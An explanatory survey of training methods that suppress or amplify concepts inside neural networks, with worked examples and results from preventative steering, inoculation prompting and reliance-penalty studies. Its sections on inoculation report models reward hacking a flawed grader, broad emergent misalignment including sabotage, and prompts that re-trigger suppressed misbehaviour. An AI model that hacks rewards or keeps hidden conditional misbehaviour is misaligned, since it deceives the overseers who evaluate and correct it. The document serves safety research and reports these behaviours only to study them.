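# Suppressing or amplifying learned concepts during training, and what can be proved about the result

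## Concepts inside a neural network, and what a guarantee about them would say

Concept-based training is a group of machine learning methods that use a neural network's internal activity to influence what the network learns. A network such as the language model behind a chatbot often represents an idea, for example that an answer flatters the user, as a pattern of activity that researchers can find and measure while the network runs. Developers can use that pattern to train the network toward the idea or away from it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied such training to image classifiers and to language models with up to 32 billion weights, and used it against flattery, harmful answers and cheating at a number puzzle.

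Experiments like these show how a trained network behaved on the inputs tested. A stronger claim needs a proof, which holds only for the stated inputs and under the stated assumptions.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list on. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples. People design this procedure, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns.

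Language models go through several kinds of training. Pretraining comes first and takes the longest. The model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. The loss is the sum of −log P over these predictions, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token adds about 1.39 to the loss if P was 0.25 and about 0.69 if P was 0.5. A model with only this training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pretrained model completing a sentence about the American president of 2006 with the right name, then continuing with unrelated web text.

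Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but applies it to example answers, which the model learns to imitate token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model that predicts people's choices, then optimise against its scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train on the pairs directly. In reinforcement learning generally, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by reading a forbidden file that contains the solution.

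*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for one openly published family of models. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight model that reasons step by step, pretraining took about 47 days and the later stages about 9. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues work, predicts that concept-based training will bring most of its early benefit in these shorter later stages, because the model has already formed most of its representations by then.

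### Directions, probes and a worked example

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or one token (a short piece of text). A language model has several dozen layers and computes an activation at each layer for every token. One of the image models that Fel and colleagues trained uses lists of 384 numbers. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and a concept direction is a direction in that space along which the points move when a concept is present.

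Two numbers are enough to see how this works. Take an invented layer with two numbers and six answers to the same question, three plain and three flattering:

| Answer | Activation | First number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, medium | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Plain, long | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Flattering, short | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Flattering, medium | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
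| Flattering, long | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The plain answers average (1, 1) and the flattering ones (3, 1). The difference of means is (2, 0), so flattery moves the activation along the first axis, and the concept direction, scaled to length one, is v = (1, 0). An activation's score along v is its first number. This score is a mediocre detector of flattery because length also changes the first number, so the long plain answer and the short flattering one both score 2.

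A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations, and a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them. Here the weights (1, −1) give 0 for every plain answer and 2 for every flattering one, because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length. The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that examples without the concept tend to score higher. The probe has an AUROC of 1, and the difference of means has one of about 0.94.

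The probe's direction detects flattery better than the difference of means, v, but it is a worse target for an intervention. Projection deletes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Projecting out v sets the first number to zero, so each flattering answer coincides with the plain answer of the same length. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves the plain answers averaging (1, 1) and the flattering ones (2, 2), so a new probe can still tell them apart. Fel and colleagues prefer the difference of means for this reason. They also give the general relation between the two directions. The best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹v, where Σ describes how activations scatter, and it agrees with v when the scatter is the same in all directions.

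Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second, small network that learns many directions, so that adding a few of them together rebuilds each activation. Its encoder reads how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder writes the direction back. In the example, a flattery feature would read with (1, −1) and write along (1, 0), and a length feature would read with (0, 1) and write along (1, 1). The activation (3, 1) is then two units of flattery plus one of length. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same distinction between reading and writing for the features "cat" and "happy", whose written directions overlap although a probe can recover each perfectly.

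All of this assumes that concepts lie along directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the claim can be tested only for a specific model, layer, concept and dataset. They give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white stones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Several models, for example, represent the days of the week on a circle. The theorems that derive linear directions from the form of a language model cover only its last layer, whereas many interventions act on middle layers.

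### When the data leave the concept open

Training rewards whatever lowers the loss, and several concepts may lower it equally well. The standard demonstration uses Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which a classifier must tell land birds from water birds. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that 73% of the pictures show land birds on land and 22% show water birds on water, while the two mismatched combinations make up 4% and 1%. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of such pictures right and every mismatched bird wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, would be zero, revealing this failure.

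Fel and colleagues built a stricter version with 2,066 training birds and no mismatches, so the rules "look at the bird" and "look at the background" both fit every training label. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem, calling a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. The resulting models performed equally well on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe one particular behaviour.

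They distinguish this from cases in which the shortcut helps on the training data. Surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions carry information about the diagnosis, so a classifier that ignores them will do worse on that data. Forbidding a concept therefore reduces training performance in some tasks but not in others.

Rewards have the same gap. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result: if training maximises a reward r while charging a price β for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best possible model is

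π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. With β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7, whether the point came from accuracy or from flattery that the raters happened to like. If the rewarded qualities are statistically independent, r splits into a sum with one term per quality, and the unwanted terms can in principle come out without disturbing the rest. Goodfire's essay has a homelier case: a model that trains on arithmetic written in pirate-speak gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate.

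### Expression and reliance

Expression is how much a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. Reliance is how much the model's output would change if the concept changed and nothing else did. Either can occur without the other. To refuse a harmful request, a model must rely on recognising the harm while keeping harmful content out of its answer. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score must stay the same if only the gender were different. Reading a résumé can show that it mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it, so a test of reliance has to involve the model's own computation.

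Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in three chat models. They computed each direction as a difference of mean activations, using the last token of the user's request for harmfulness and the last token of the whole prompt for refusal. They then followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models tended to agree that it could when the harmfulness direction was added, but still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added. Training that removed a model's representation of harm might therefore also remove its grounds for refusing.

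Finding a concept in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made this point against a line of research that had treated accurate probes as evidence of what a model does. In Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), probes separated German texts by people from texts by AI systems well, yet the models' own answers about who wrote them often ranked the texts in reverse. The Waterbirds classifiers behave similarly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that models that relied heavily on the background reached almost 94% worst-group accuracy when the background was removed from the test images, so they had also learned to recognize the bird.

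### The goal as a constraint

Fel and colleagues write the goal of concept-based training as a constrained problem. Let θ stand for all the weights, R(θ) for the task loss, and ω(θ) for a measure, never negative, of how far the model violates a rule about a concept. Then

minimise R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the violation the developer will tolerate. In practice one usually minimises a single sum,

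R(θ) + λ·ω(θ),

with λ setting the price of a violation. For a rule about expression, ω can be the average concept score of the text that the model generates. For a rule about reliance it can be the average squared rate at which the output changes along the concept direction. To train toward a concept, developers reverse the sign of the concept's score.

In the two-number example, suppose the next layer computes an output with weights w = (1, 1). Flattery adds 2 to the first number and so 2 to the output, and the reliance penalty is (w·v)² = 1. With w = (0, 1), the penalty is 0. A penalty along the probe's direction (1, −1) would be 0 for w = (1, 1), because the two are perpendicular, even though the output depends on flattery.

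How strongly the sum enforces the rule depends on λ. If both sets of weights have a task loss of 0.10, the set that ignores flattery has the lower total for any positive λ. If relying on flattery lowers the task loss to 0.05, then at λ = 0.01 the total is 0.06 for the weights that rely on it and 0.10 for those that ignore it, so minimizing the sum favors the shortcut. At λ = 0.1 the first total rises to 0.15, so the weights that ignore flattery have the lower total.

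Developers can intervene in four places:

- **Activations.** They can project a concept out during training, or use preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the weights need not learn the concept.
- **Loss or reward.** They can add a penalty as above, or subtract a concept score from the reward.
- **Data and prompts.** They can drop the examples that teach the concept, or use inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model does not adopt it when the prompt is absent.
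- **The layout of the network.** They can reserve a part of the network for a concept from the start. Gradient routing, for example, confines the updates from chosen data to chosen weights.

Bhalla and colleagues treat steering, reward correction, prompting and filtering as one operation, because each removes the unwanted concept's contribution from the learning signal.

### Four questions about any guarantee

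A guarantee is a proved statement about a model. It specifies what it covers (a representation, an output or a whole training run), which inputs it holds for, which readers it holds against, its assumptions and any probability of failure. Even held-out accuracy supports a modest guarantee. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a promise about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution, so it does not guarantee performance on any particular input or on data from other distributions.

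Fel and colleagues prove a small theorem about their reliance penalties for a final layer that outputs a weighted sum, w·z + b, of an activation z. The penalties they consider are zero exactly when w·v = 0, meaning that the output ignores v, the direction taken to represent the concept. If some solution with the lowest task loss already ignores v, then for every positive penalty weight λ, the solutions to the penalised problem are exactly the lowest-loss solutions that ignore v. This holds for any inputs whose activations vary along v. The theorem does not show that the concept is hidden, so it does not need to specify which readers might detect it. It assumes that the layer is linear, that the activations stay fixed, and that training finds the exact minimum. The direction v must also be the concept's actual direction, or the penalty constrains something else.

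Concept erasure means changing a representation so that a stated class of detectors can no longer recover the concept, so a claim of erasure applies only to that class. Suppose a model represents flattering answers at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and plain ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0) and no linear probe can separate them, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every flattering answer and −1 for every plain one. A theorem about linear erasure does not rule out a nonlinear encoding like this. Monitorability, meaning how well a concept can still be detected inside a model after training, also depends on the detector. Fel and colleagues therefore test five: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and a separate model.

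The assumption of fixed activations fails whenever the layers below keep training. Flattery might then come to change the second number in the example instead of the first. This is called re-encoding, where a blocked concept reappears along another direction. Weights of (0, 1) would still incur no penalty along the old direction v, but flattery would again raise the output.

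## Experiments that supply an unwanted concept during training so that the model does not learn it

A model can defeat a penalty on a concept direction by re-encoding the concept. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting instead supply the unwanted concept from outside the weights, and only during training. A training step changes the weights only to the extent that the network's output still differs from the training data. For example, if the data contains flattery and the steering or prompt already accounts for it, the weights have less flattery left to learn.

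### A one-parameter example

Suppose a set of example answers is flattering, and the network would fit them best if its activation at one layer shifted by 1 along v, the flattery direction. Let u be the shift that the weights produce, and the only number that training can change. The trainer adds c times v to the activation, so the total shift is u + c and the loss is

L(u) = ½ (u + c − 1)².

The slope of the loss is u + c − 1, so training moves u from 0 to 1 − c, where the slope is zero. The trainer then removes the added vector, and the deployed network keeps a shift of only 1 − c.

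With c = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and the network learns all the flattery. With c = 0.5 it learns half. With c = 1 the slope is zero from the first step, so the weights do not move. With c = 1.5 the weights settle at a shift of −0.5, and the deployed network flatters less than it did before training. With c = −0.5, which subtracts the vector during training, the weights learn a shift of 1.5, and once the subtraction stops the network flatters more than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

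The training answers that carry the unwanted concept usually teach something useful too. Suppose they also teach a shift of 1 along a second direction, for clear explanation. If the added vector v has no component along that direction, the weights learn the full shift. If each unit of v also adds 0.4 along it, then at coefficient c = 1 the vector supplies 0.4 of the shift and the weights learn only 0.6.

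The example assumes that training runs to the exact minimum, that every input needs the same shift, and that the rest of the network works the same way with and without the vector. Real fine-tuning stops earlier. Some answers are more flattering than others, so a constant shift is too large for some and too small for others. The later layers adapt to activations that contain the vector, but after deployment they receive activations without it. Most importantly, a large network can learn a behaviour that appears only while the vector is being added.

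Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a version of this calculation that allows for the last problem. They supply the concept through a sentence in the training prompt rather than a vector. Let T* be the level of a trait that the training data reward, and s the level that the added sentence already draws from the untrained model. After training, the trait level under an ordinary prompt has changed by

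k · (T* − s),

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over once the sentence is gone. The one-parameter example is the case k = 1, T* = 1 and s = c. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini they estimated k for 32 combinations of training data, added sentence and trait, and found it close to 1, slightly lower for large changes. They also ran into the problem of the impure vector. When the data were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training blocked the brevity and kept almost all the playfulness. When the data were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness blocked the empathy as well, because playful answers tend to be empathetic already.

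### Preventative steering

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe preventative steering in *Inoculation Adapters*. A language model writes 50 questions likely to bring out the unwanted trait and five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other elicits its opposite. The model to be trained answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers keep the pairs in which the prompts had the intended effect. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, then subtract the mean for the opposite trait from the mean for the unwanted trait to get a vector v. During fine-tuning, they replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv for every token, but they leave h unchanged at deployment.

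Developers try several values of α because they don't know beforehand which one corresponds to c = 1. The length of v comes from the contrast between prompts, not from the shift that the training data require. Riché and colleagues tried 1 and 5, and 5 worked better.

Earlier evidence for the method came from capability tests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured its other effects. They fine-tuned three chat models on data demonstrating either sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) or hallucination (inventing facts), and added the matching vector with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each step they measured the trait, the coherence of the answers, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also ran three safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures the share of harmful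 requests that a model fulfils (attack success), StrongREJECT grades how much an answer helps with a harmful request, and the unsafe part of XSTest measures how often a model complies with unsafe prompts.

Fine-tuning without steering raised the traits from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The table shows what steering then changed, in per cent.

| Trait in data and vector | Model | Trait at coefficient 3 | HarmBench at 0 | HarmBench at 3 |
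|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated at rates above 96%. Coherence held steady, and MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any sweep, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed the change in refusals.

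Here the side effect was mostly beneficial. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering (coefficient 0), attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 72% of the time, against 20% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on invented answers weakens refusal and that steering counteracts this, which may explain part of the side effect. In terms of the one-parameter example, the vector may carry more of "answer whatever the user asks" than of "make things up", leaving the weights less of the first behavior to learn. No experiment in the audit separates these effects.

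For sycophancy, the safety changes were small and inconsistent across benchmarks. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench ended where it began, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each point is a single run on a coarse grid without confidence intervals, so the 3.7-point rise on Llama may be noise. The 68-point fall on Qwen2.5-7B is much harder to attribute to noise, although the shape of the curve between the end points remains uncertain. The layers for Qwen2.5-14B were chosen by scaling up the 7B model's choices and may not be the best ones.

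Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering with other methods in nine set-ups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off between the two traits than projecting the unwanted concept out during training, as concept ablation fine-tuning does. This is some evidence that supplying a concept works better than deleting it, but the confidence intervals are wide, results varied a lot between set-ups, and the researchers found the directions to project out in a different way from the original method.

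### Inoculation prompting with example answers

A prompt can supply a trait without access to activations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions without the prompt in English, often in capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect.

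The next experiments tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it misbehave broadly. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow task.

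The prompt's meaning matters. A prompt worded much like an effective one but with no mention of the faulty code gave no protection, which suggests that extra text alone does not produce the effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. During the second training, the prompt "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, so the learned association explains only part of the result.

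Wichers and colleagues worked with smaller open models on four faults: code that passes only the visible test, restaurant ratings that depend on whether a review mentions ambiance, agreement with a user's arithmetic, and abusive replies on Reddit. In each setting, suitable prompts reduced the fault while the model still learned most of what it should. With two of the four prompts, one model trained only on cheating code wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Their formula predicts that a prompt reduces the fault more if it elicits the fault more strongly before training. Across prompts, the correlation between elicitation and reduction was 0.57 for cheating code, 0.57 for agreement, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for ratings.

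However, small changes in wording had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise less, but it still agreed with wrong answers. The rule for choosing prompts did not work for a base model that did not follow instructions, because no prompt made it cheat. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

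Later studies disagree about how far the method extends. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong prompt cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion weights, and that prompts eliciting the trait protected better than placebo prompts. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method failed on a version of the arithmetic task rebuilt so that models could not learn a shortcut. A good answer had to correct the user's mistake, and the trained models rarely did so. A lower rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether models answer correctly.

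### Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a prompt that permits cheating can also lead to more cheating. The best-known use of such a prompt is at Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models which learned reward hacking during production training went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Adding a prompt that framed reward hacking as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, according to Riché and colleagues, even though the models still learned to hack.

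In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), reward hackers trained with a prompt that presented hacking as aligned behaviour likewise scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that never learned to hack. Synthetic documents meant to instil the same belief did not prevent the misalignment, even though the model expressed the belief when questioned and held to it in debate. A model's stated view of hacking and the context in which it practises hacking evidently have different effects on what it learns.

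Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that named the particular fault. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the prompted model produces the cheating itself, so the prompt already accounts for whatever form it takes. In supervised fine-tuning, example answers written by someone else may contain faults that a general prompt would not have produced.

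A test that counted the hacking itself gave a worse result. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader accepted any testing function that the model defined and that ran without an error, so an empty function earned full marks. The inoculation runs used a training prompt in favour of hacking, and the other runs used one describing a programmer. Every model was tested under several prompts. The table gives mean percentages, where "hacking" means defining a testing function that the grader accepts alongside an incorrect solution.

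| Training | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, no system prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it | Accuracy, programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 49.8 | 41.8 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7 | 23.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Penalty on change under the training prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 |

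Inoculation prompting lowered hacking only partly and unreliably, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points on the 23.3% figure. It also lost most of the gain in accuracy. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, which concerned the spread from hacking to other misconduct, but a developer who wants less hacking cannot assume that the same prompt will reduce it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose persona-preserving regularisation, which trains the model on the task under the programmer prompt and adds a penalty when its answers without a system prompt drift from the original model's. The method supplies no concept, so nobody has to describe the hack in advance. The result is striking for hacking but less certain for accuracy, because standard deviations of up to 6 points make the gains hard to compare, and standard training brought no gain without a system prompt (43.3% before and after).

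The paper also describes 120 models trained on four behaviours under 15 different prompts, and measures how far each prompt moved the activations from their position under the default prompt. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When a model was first trained to answer under a given prompt as it does by default, behaviours it later learned under that prompt spread more widely. An inoculation prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" may therefore work partly by taking the model far from its usual persona, so that the behaviour it learns there does not carry over to that persona.

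### How the behaviour comes back

Behaviour that remains tied to a prompt can return when that prompt is used. Tan and colleagues had already found that other system prompts brought misalignment back. The conference version of their *Inoculation Prompting* has a more cautious subtitle, with "can reduce trait expression" replacing the earlier claim that prompts "suppress" traits.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked systematically for prompts that trigger misaligned answers. After they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

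In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten runs when the model was tested without a system prompt. Restoring the prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. Results varied widely between runs, and under one loosely related prompt some models never claimed to be Hitler while others did so 90% of the time.

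Training on the model's own answers reduces misalignment, as Mallen's observation would suggest, but does not always eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues had models give obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained on those answers. When tested with the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Under prompts similar or opposite in meaning to the inoculation prompt, they detected no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

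*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an attempt to confine misbehaviour to an invented "quarantine" token, used in place of an ordinary prompt. But every cue resembling the training context raised misalignment, and the model often still misbehaved when the token was replaced with English synonyms or the prompt was negated.

Riché and colleagues tried supplying the trait in a form that users cannot reproduce. They first trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the unwanted trait alone. They then froze this adapter, kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on the task, and discarded it afterwards. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting left surprising triggers, they found none after using the plain version of this method. The method also worked where prompting did not, such as with a cipher that the model could not yet write. However,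 the model learned less of the wanted trait, and variants that recovered more of it brought back some of the triggers.

### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

Most of this evidence comes from counting a behaviour with and without the intervention, using the same questions. If the models differ in nothing else and the researchers repeat the training several times, the difference shows that the intervention caused a change on those questions, but not why. In the formula of Wichers and colleagues, a trait that the data reward at level 1 changes by k(1 − s) under an ordinary prompt, where s is how strongly the training prompt already draws out the trait and k is how much of the learned change carries over to the ordinary prompt. A training prompt that already draws out 90% of the trait, with full carry-over (s = 0.9, k = 1), gives a change of 0.1. An irrelevant training prompt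 with almost no carry-over (s = 0, k = 0.1) also gives 0.1, but that model has learned the whole trait and shows it whenever the training prompt is used again.

When the prompt does not itself elicit the wanted trait, that trait helps to tell these cases apart, because it appears in full in the first and at a tenth of its level in the second. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a post by Riché and Warncke, reports that even fixed, arbitrary training prompts can stop traits from appearing when those prompts are absent. Rewording the inoculation prompt from example to example weakened this dependence on the prompt and restored the wanted trait, but also brought back some of the unwanted one. Part of the apparent suppression in earlier experiments therefore came from the change of prompt between training and testing.

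A count also covers only the prompts tested. Dubiński and colleagues ask eight questions 100 times each. If all 800 answers are harmless and we treat them as independent, the true rate of misaligned answers is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but only for those eight questions under that system prompt. In their tests, a GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25.0% of the time when the system prompt required answers in the form of a Python string.

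Some prompts make any model behave worse, so testing under more prompts needs its own baseline. Riché and colleagues subtract the rise that the same prompt causes in the original model. If a prompt raises the rate of unwanted behaviour from 1% to 21% in the trained model and from 0% to 5% in the original, they attribute 15 percentage points to the training. Activations may help testers choose which prompts to try. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to the inoculation prompt's. This helps a developer who knows the inoculation prompt, but not an outside tester who has only the finished model.

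## Experiments that penalise a model for relying on a concept

A developer can train a model so that an unwanted concept has no influence on its output, instead of supplying that concept during training. One way is projection, which removes the concept's direction from the activations before they reach the later layers. The other is a reliance penalty, which leaves the activations unchanged and raises the loss when moving them along that direction would change the output.

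### Projection during training

To project out a concept with direction v, scaled to length one, the training program replaces the activation z at a chosen layer with

z − (z·v)v.

The later layers receive no input along the direction v, and the gradient passed back to the earlier layers has no component along v either. The earlier layers may still learn to represent the concept along another direction.

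Suppose the later layers are a linear readout, meaning they output a weighted sum, w·z + b. The starting weights are w = (0.5, 0.2), and flattery adds 2 to the first number in z. While projection holds that number at zero, the first weight has no effect on the loss, so training leaves it at 0.5. If the developer deploys the model without the projection, flattery again raises the output by 1. Fel and colleagues note that this happens with any linear readout, so the projection has to stay in place after training.

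Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used projection to prevent emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. The original model read identical answers twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. Nadaf kept the few directions that accounted for most of the difference in activations. After ordinary fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When those directions were projected out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, none were. Projecting out the same number of random directions had no effect, and neither did applying the projection to the weight updates instead of the activations. However, the model trained with activation projection also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. This did not matter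 here because the behaviour was itself harmful, but the result gives no evidence that projection can block harmful learning while preserving useful learning.

### The penalty and two attributions

A reliance penalty acts on the weight that projection leaves untouched. Let s(z) be a number that the later layers compute from the activation z, such as a classifier's score for "water bird". An attribution ν(z, v) measures how much the concept contributes to s, and the penalty is its average square over the training examples:

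ω = E[ ν(z, v)² ].

Fel and colleagues compare seven attributions. The simplest is the gradient along v, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in that direction:

ν = ∇s(z)·v.

Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the activation's component along v:

ν = (∇s(z)·v)(z·v).

For a linear readout, s(z) = w·z + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the two penalties become

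(w·v)² and E[(z·v)²] · (w·v)².

The factor E[(z·v)²] does not depend on w and is positive if the activations vary along v, so both penalties are zero exactly when w·v = 0. For the six invented answers with two-number activations, the factor is about 5.67. The penalties differ only by this factor, and a developer can offset it by adjusting the penalty weight λ.

The rest of the theorem about these penalties follows because weights that reach the lowest task loss with w·v = 0 have zero penalty, while any weights with w·v ≠ 0 have a task loss at least as high and a positive penalty.

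Adding a constant vector, as preventative steering does, doesn't have this effect on a linear readout, because the bias b can cancel the shift and leave the best weights w unchanged. An older idea is to penalise the loss's gradient instead of the output's. With squared error and a linear readout, that penalty equals the task loss times (w·v)², so it is zero at every perfect fit, including one that relies only on the shortcut. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) had already penalised the output's gradient along a bias direction to correct image classifiers after their initial training.

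Attributions can disagree when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose the output is max(0, z₁ − 1), where z₁ is the first number. At z₁ = 0.5, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, yet adding 2 to z₁ would raise the output by 1.5. Some of the other attributions instead compare the output before and after changing the component along v. Deletion sets that component to zero, noise adds a random amount to it, and shuffle replaces it with the component from another example.

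### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, a pretrained image model, on their 2,066 Waterbirds pictures in which the bird matched its background, then tested it on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. A model relying only on the background would score zero, so the network must have used both bird and background. Applying the penalty at the last layer while training all weights raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution method. These figures are averages of three runs.

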